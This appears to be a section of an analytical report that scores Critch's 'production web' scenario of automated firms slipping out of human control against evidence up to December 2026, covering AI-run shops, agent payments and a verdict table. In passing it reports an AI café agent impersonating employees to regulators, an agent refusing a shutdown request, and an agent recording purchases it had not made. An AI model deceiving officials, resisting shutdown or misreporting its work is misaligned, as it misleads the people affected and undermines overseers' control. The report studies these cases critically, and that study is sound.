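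### Language models as graders

Human graders are slow. Arb's study of the three science fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, mostly to collect texts, but people also had to score hundreds of predictions. An obvious alternative is to have a language model grade the predictions.

The first attempts at grading with language models were not very good. In an early test described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 grade predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov. Of ten predictions that matched ones in Arb's list, seven received the same correctness score that Arb had given them. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the result probably overstates their agreement. With only ten predictions, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

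In Spicer's test on Kokotajlo's story in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini differed from his correctness score by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The test covered only the sections for 2022 and 2023, where Spicer had marked 12 predictions correct, 5 ambiguous and 2 wrong. If the comparison included all 19, a grader who marked everything "unambiguously right" without reading it would have come closer to his scores, with an average difference of 0.47. The model couldn't search the web, though, and Spicer often thought it was missing a fact that a search would have found. It also graded a claim about 2030, which a date check would have prevented.

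Newer systems do search the web. In 2026 a research team used such agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later, and estimated that about 95% of the answers were correct. This is a big improvement on o3-mini, so an AI grader is worth using for a claim such as "25% of large firms let software place most routine orders", if somebody publishes the data. However, those agents were answering questions designed to have clear answers, so their accuracy is weak evidence that they can judge whether a company's directors understand its decisions.

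A model grader also has weaknesses that a person may not. It may have been trained on essays about the production web and repeat their verdicts. Ten runs of one model aren't ten independent graders, because they share the same training. The model's training data also covers the years since 2021, so it is poorly suited to judging how difficult a claim was at the time.

A sensible arrangement is to have two people grade every claim, use a model as a third grader, and record the model's version. The model gives its verdicts and sources before anyone compares results. The people then check the sources wherever its verdict differs from theirs. They also check the sources in a random sample of the cases where all three agree, because all three can rely on the same inaccurate press release.

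## A worked scorecard for the production web

The grader now scores Critch's twelve claims on evidence up to December 2026. Most of that evidence appeared before she froze her list, so this score is only a baseline. She found the evidence by searching rather than by sampling articles at random, and no second grader has checked her verdicts yet.

### Coding and management

Software has taken over more of the engineer's work than of the manager's. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote the vast majority of its own code. Both companies sell coding tools, and neither statement measures how much of an engineer's job has been automated. If an engineer spends a third of her week writing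 code, software that writes all of it has automated a third of her job.

Some start-ups have gone much further. In The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), one founder claims that his company did 18 months of "old world" development in the three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. People who can't write code describe a product aloud and let agents build it. An investor describes a drug start-up that had reached animal testing without hiring anyone. Its founder told her that agents had driven everything from the choice of disease to the trial design. These are founders' accounts, one of them second-hand, so they show what a few people say they can do but give little evidence of how common it is.

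Coding came first in Critch's version 1b too, but events since then have not followed his order. In 1b, a member of the production web develops the management software after the web has formed. In September 2026, when no such web existed, a San Francisco start-up called Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes Pion as a research preview with a waiting list. Critch treats the order as optional, so it does not affect the score.

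### Shops with an AI manager

The best-documented trials of AI management began in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, which they named Claudius, run a small shop for Anthropic's staff from a fridge in an office lunchroom. Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. After this first phase, Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a record of what Claudius had paid for its stock. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

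People still did much of the work. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Staff stocked the shelves and stepped in when customers were difficult. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, and gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

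In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, along with a three-year lease in San Francisco that cost $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people. By September it had about $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. (He also called Luna a decent manager, because it was flexible about time off.)

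*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a dismissal in August that resembles Critch's management software directing staff. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The case fits claim 1 less well than its headline suggests, because people prompted, checked and completed the one decision it describes.

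Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. It took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By May its sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*). Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and that the baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

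Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic than these results suggest. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he doubts that people could run the vending machine much better. He expects full automation in about two years for a company like Walmart and about five for health care. But when about 25 Fortune journalists sent an Andon Labs agent their requests before a conference, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before. Petersson admitted that the agent does well with one task but struggles with a hundred at once, and managers usually have to handle many tasks at once.

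### Who is paying whom

Claim 4 is about firms that trade with other firms, but much of what companies call "agentic commerce" is software that shops for people. Google's AP2 protocol uses signed "mandates" that set out what an agent may buy and within what limits, as CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* explains. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets a customer complete a purchase inside a chat. In both cases, a person authorises software to get something they want. Outsiders can't see the full volume of either protocol, so the grader has only announcements as evidence, and she doesn't score those.

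A third protocol, x402, comes closer to the claim. A program requests data from a website, receives a price, signs a payment and repeats the request. A developer has already put money in the program's wallet, so nobody approves individual purchases. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million of these payments on one blockchain, Base, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. About 90% of the active wallets in the study received more money within 30 days, which suggests that developers use them for ongoing work.

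The sums are tiny, and most of the buyers are probably not agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two sources, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. An ordinary script leaves the same record as an AI agent, so Hodge looked for behaviour that seemed more like an agent's. A strict test attributed 0.6% of the remaining money to agents, and a permissive one 7.5%:

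$25.62 million × 0.006 ≈ $0.15 million

$25.62 million × 0.075 ≈ $1.9 million

These totals cover about 16 months. Both tests rely on variation in payment size, so they miss an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price, and the true share could be higher. But even if agents had made every screened purchase, the total would be roughly a year's sales at one American supermarket.

Other counts differ widely, mainly because they include different things. Bitquery found about $2.6 billion of payments on five blockchains in August 2026, but $2.3 billion of that was on Arbitrum, where almost all of it went through a single contract that moves money between blockchains. Some of the activity is also fake. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article by the investor a16z crypto, contrasts the $24 million reported for one 30-day period with the $3 million that appeared on blockchains.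 An analyst reduced the $3 million to $1.6 million by removing wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles. Visa's *Agentic Payments* likewise uses totals that exclude identified fake and test payments. Growth has also been unsteady. CryptoSlate puts the adjusted volume in May 2026 at 77% below its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million, although the number of payments had recovered.

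None of these counts shows who owns the buyer and the seller. If a company run by people lets a script buy weather data for a cent, software trades with software, but no automated firm is involved. The grader therefore can't use x402 to measure claim 4, though it would be a sensible place to look for the first signs. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, the issuer of the main digital dollar on x402 expects card networks to handle purchases that consumers start and digital dollars to handle payments between machines. If that division lasts, the two kinds of trade will be easier to separate.

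A simulation gives some support to the idea that automated firms would prefer each other. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built the Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents buy for simulated customers from AI agents that represent businesses. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as a better product. If real purchasing software behaved like this, automated sellers would have a large advantage with automated buyers, as Critch and Russell suggested in 2023. But some of the models were also easy to manipulate, so a company has good reason to keep a person in charge of its large purchases.

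### Mines, power grids and courts

Claim 5 requires almost complete automation in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing. Parts of the materials industry had automated a surprising amount before Critch wrote. By 2019 the mining company Rio Tinto was moving iron ore across Western Australia on driverless trains, with staff supervising from Perth. Software already balances supply and demand on power grids from second to second, but North American reliability rules require certified human operators in the control rooms.

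In the most striking construction case, The Irish Times reports that the founders of a Helsinki start-up gave an agent roughly $500,000 to build a laboratory. The agent buys the instruments and instructs the contractors. It has taken over much of the project manager's job, but people still do the building, so the case supports claim 1 more than claim 5. All of these operations also depend on many outside suppliers.

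Most American states have adopted a 1999 model law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A company is still responsible for its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A European Union directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to extend product liability to software. Only individuals can claim under it, so a firm that loses money on an automated deal has to rely on its contract or other law.

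These rules work only if someone can identify the company behind the software. Hodge found that registering an agent's owner is voluntary and that most participants don't do it. Payments are also too small to trigger most value-based checks and too numerous for checks designed around human customers. In Critch's version 1a, digital currencies leave auditors without a paper trail. The x402 payments are in digital currency but appear permanently on public ledgers, so auditors have a trail but often lack the names of the parties. The switch to digital currency is probably the closest match between 1a's text and the news, but it earns almost no credit because the companies in 1c use banks and don't need it.

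Claim 10, that the law finds no harm because goods are cheap, hasn't been tested. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, was keeping rents too high. That case doesn't show how a court would treat automated firms with low prices.

### The twelve verdicts

The grader gives each claim one of five statuses. "Met" means the claim holds as she worded it, and "partly met" means an important part of it holds. "Not met" means the claim could have come true by now but has not. A claim is "condition not reached" if an earlier step still has to happen, and "late-stage" if most of the story has to happen first. Claim 12 is late-stage.

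| Claim | Best evidence | Status | Strongest counter-evidence | What would change the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software automates most of a manager's or engineer's job | Founders who can't code build products with agents (November 2026, The Irish Times) | Partly met | Commits rose 180% but releases only 30% (2026, Demirer and colleagues) | Records from several large firms show software doing over half of either job |
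| 2. The software spreads through nearly every industry | 17% to 20% of US firms used AI (May 2026, U.S. Census Bureau) | Condition not reached | 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer functions (January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | Claim 1 holds in one industry |
| 3. Firms that do not automate fall behind | Startups that learned how others use AI earned more (2026, field experiment) | Condition not reached (mechanism: grade 1) | No documented firm has lost business because a rival automated | Claim 2 holds |
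| 4. Mostly automated firms trade with each other | Over 138 million small payments without individual approval (October 2026, Grigera Naón) | Condition not reached | Agents made 0.6% to 7.5% of screened purchases by value (September 2026, Hodge) | Many mostly automated firms exist |
| 5. Together they need no outside input | An agent manages the building of a laboratory (November 2026, The Irish Times) | Condition not reached | Contractors do the building (same source) | Firms in all four sectors automate almost everything |
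| 6. The software improves itself | AI probably sped up Anthropic's research (November 2026, METR) | Late-stage | People still direct that research | The web forms |
| 7. Machines replace nearly all the workers | A drug start-up has no employees (November 2026, The Irish Times) | Late-stage | Clerks still do the physical work in Luna's shop (September 2026, Slashdot) | Claims 5 and 6 hold |
| 8. Regulators lose track | Most agents have no registered owner (September 2026, Hodge) | Late-stage | x402 payments are on public ledgers (same source) | The web forms |
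| 9. Boards cannot tell whom the firms serve | Luna forgot its own policy for months (August 2026, Stan) | Late-stage | Its owners noticed and intervened (same source) | The web's firms become fully automated |
| 10. The law finds no harm | The RealPage case concerned high prices (2024, US Justice Department) | Late-stage | Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake (2024, Canadian tribunal) | The web forms and its goods are cheap |
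| 11. People cannot stop the firms | An agent refused a journalist's request to shut itself down (June 2026, Lichtenberg) | Late-stage | Staff took the shop back from an impostor chief executive (December 2025, Anthropic) | People agree that the firms are dangerous |
| 12. Resources that people need run out | None | Late-stage | None yet | The firms escape human control |

### Claims that are hard to call

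A sympathetic grader could mark claim 1 as met, since some engineers now write hardly any code themselves. But she would have to treat reviewing, testing and launching software as a minor part of the job, which is hard to justify given Demirer and colleagues' data. A strict grader could say that nothing has been met, because no large firm has published evidence that software does most of either job. "Partly met" covers a wide range, but it is the fairest grade because the job has lost one of its main tasks.

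Claim 1 expires five years after software can do most of the work "in tests", but the grader never named the test. If she counts from November 2025, when several founders say the tools became good enough, the claim has to come true by November 2030. Someone who thinks no existing test covers most of an engineer's job would say the five years haven't started. She should choose a test now and record the choice as a dated correction.

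Claim 4 depends on which firms count as mostly automated, and even one small shop is hard to classify. Lichtenberg presents Luna's shop as part of an experiment with no human decision-makers, but an SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot says people have to rubber-stamp every decision. If the reporter is right, the shop fails the grader's test that 80% of decisions be made without human approval. Either way, one shop isn't "many such firms". The grader had left "many" undefined, so she now sets it at 100 firms with annual sales above $10 million. She uses sales because a minimum number of employees would exclude the firms the story is about.

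The Stockholm café's agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS. This is worth recording because it shows that an agent running a business can deceive an official. But it doesn't count towards claim 8, that regulators can't trace how the web makes and pays for its goods, because the city could presumably find out who runs the café by visiting it.

The refusal to shut down is similar. A journalist asked the agent to terminate itself and return control to a person, and it refused. The journalist didn't own it, and nobody else depended on it. Its owners could have switched it off, so we learn something about how the agent answers strangers but almost nothing about claim 11.

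### The six indicators today

Nobody publishes a current value for any of the six indicators. The table lists the nearest available evidence and the reason the grader can't use it instead.

| Indicator and threshold | Value in December 2026 | Nearest evidence | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsupervised orders: 25% of large firms | Unknown | 40% of respondents at firms with over $1 billion in revenue report scaling up agents | The survey didn't ask about orders or approval |
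| 2. Falling behind: below 0.9 in three of five industries | Not yet testable | Growth at AI users and non-users | Claim 2 has to hold first |
| 3. Preferred partners: ratio of at least 2 | Not yet testable | Agents' share of x402 purchases | The wallets' owners are mostly unknown |
| 4. Self-sufficiency: below 5% outside spending | No group to measure | Automated mines and laboratories | All of them rely on outside suppliers |
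| 5. Dropped checks: 20 points further in crowded markets | Unknown | x402 buyers need no approval for each payment | No comparison with sheltered markets |
| 6. Failed shutdowns: 20% of at least 30 orders | No known cases | One agent's refusal | The request did not come from an owner, court or regulator |

The grader finds two mistakes in the indicator when she tries to fill in the first row. Supermarkets have used software to reorder stock for decades, so the true figure could already exceed 25% without AI. She corrects this by counting only orders for which the software chose the supplier or negotiated the price. The denominator, firms with at least 250 employees, also excludes a company that earns tens of millions with almost no staff. She adds firms with annual sales above $50 million, however few people they employ, and will report the indicator with and without both corrections.

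For the fifth row, the size of the decision matters. CryptoSlate estimates that each manual approval costs 3 to 10 cents if the approver's time is worth $25 an hour. Checking a one-cent payment therefore costs more than the payment itself, so even a monopoly would drop the check. The removal of checks would suggest that competition was responsible only if the decisions were large enough to make the cost of approval trivial.

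### The profile

| Status | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Met | None | 0 |
| Partly met | 1 | 1 |
| Not met | None | 0 |
| Condition not reached | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Late-stage | 6 to 12 | 7 |

Five years after Critch published the production web, one of its twelve claims is partly true and the other eleven depend on events that haven't happened yet. No claim is scored "not met", but that doesn't count in the story's favor, because none of the claims has yet had a full chance to fail.

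A percentage would hide that only one of the story's 12 claims can be tested yet. If a partly met claim earns half a mark, the story scores 0.5 out of 12, or 4%. If the scorer leaves out the claims that nobody can test yet, the same verdicts give 0.5 out of 1, or 50%.

The profile is also less sensitive to the grader's sympathies. A grader who marked claim 1 as met in the software industry would start the clock on claim 2 and could call it partly met. Her profile would have one claim met, one partly met, three waiting for a condition and seven late-stage. A stricter colleague might move claim 1 to "condition not reached" because its clock hasn't started. The two graders would still agree on ten of the twelve claims.

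### From the profile to a likelihood ratio

This scorecard compares the production web story with ordinary automation, the account in which AI remains a tool. The grader reduces the evidence to four observations and estimates how likely each was by December 2026. The first number in each cell is the observation's probability under the production web story, and the second is its probability under ordinary automation. The first three observations share a cause, better language models, so each estimate is conditional on the rows above it. All the probabilities are invented.

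| Observation | Middle estimate | Sympathetic grader | Sceptical grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software writes much of the code at many firms, and engineers still review and ship it | 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 1.17 | 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.60 | 0.70 ÷ 0.70 = 1.00 |
| AI manages a few small businesses, with frequent human help and mixed profits | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50 | 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 |
| Programs buy from programs without approval, for tiny sums | 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25 | 0.50 ÷ 0.30 = 1.67 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |
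| No group of mostly automated firms trades mainly with each other | 0.95 ÷ 0.99 = 0.96 | 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1.00 | 0.80 ÷ 0.99 = 0.81 |
| **All four together** | **1.4** | **4.0** | **0.32** |
| A starting probability of 20% becomes | 26% | 50% | 7% |

The middle estimate is very slightly in favour of the production web. The other two estimates differ by a factor of about 12, even though both graders accept every verdict in the table of claims.

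Their biggest disagreement is about the shops. The sympathetic grader notes that Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and that its successors were soon hiring staff and renting premises. She would not have expected anyone to give AI a corporate card so soon if it were going to remain a tool. She regards the eggs and the forgotten attendance policy as ordinary early mistakes.

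The sceptic points out that Andon Labs automated the management of these businesses for research, whereas in Critch's story competition forces companies to do it. According to Observer, the founders wrote on their blog that they have no plans for a chain of AI-run shops and want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. If the competitive pressure were strong, the sceptic would expect at least a few ordinary companies to have automated their managers for profit by now. The nearest candidate is the start-up Skyfall, which plans to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, with the aim of doubling its revenue. This was still only a plan when PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described it in July.

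This is a good objection, and it explains why the middle estimate gives the shops a ratio of 1 despite their rapid improvement. The shops are evidence that the software is becoming capable of management, which ordinary automation also allows, but not that anyone has to use it.

On payments, the sympathetic grader points to the rise in their number from about 1,500 to more than 138 million. The sceptic replies that little money is involved. Hodge estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, and a company could let software buy one-cent pieces of data forever without giving up any important decision. On the last row, the sympathetic grader thinks five years is too soon to expect a group of automated firms under any account, so its absence doesn't count against the story. The sceptic thinks that if competition were as strong as in the story, there was about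 a one-in-five chance that such a group would have appeared already.

Anyone who publishes one of these ratios should put the profile above it. A ratio of 1.4 could also describe a story with six confirmed claims and two serious failures, which is very different from a story that has hardly been tested. The ratio also depends on which rival the reader chooses. Gradual disempowerment predicts nearly the same four observations as the production web, so the ratio against it would be close to 1, but the profile would not change.

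### When to score again

The next regular score is due in December 2027 and the one after that in December 2028, when the period in the grader's sampling frame ends. She uses the same claims, with both corrected and uncorrected versions of the first indicator. A new score should come sooner if any of these events occurs:

- A national statistics office publishes the share of firms whose software places orders without approval.
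- Independent auditors confirm that a company with annual sales above $50 million is mostly automated.
- A well-documented company loses business because a rival automated, and then automates or shrinks.
- Purchases that pass Hodge's strict test, or an equivalent one, exceed $100 million in a month.
- An order to suspend an automated operation remains unfulfilled after 90 days because too many people or firms depend on it.

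The $100 million threshold is arbitrary, but it is roughly 10,000 times the current monthly figure, so a burst of speculation in digital tokens is unlikely to reach it. She doesn't rescore the story for a new model, a new payment protocol or the appointment of an AI chief executive, because there will be many of those before December 2027 and she would be rescoring every week.
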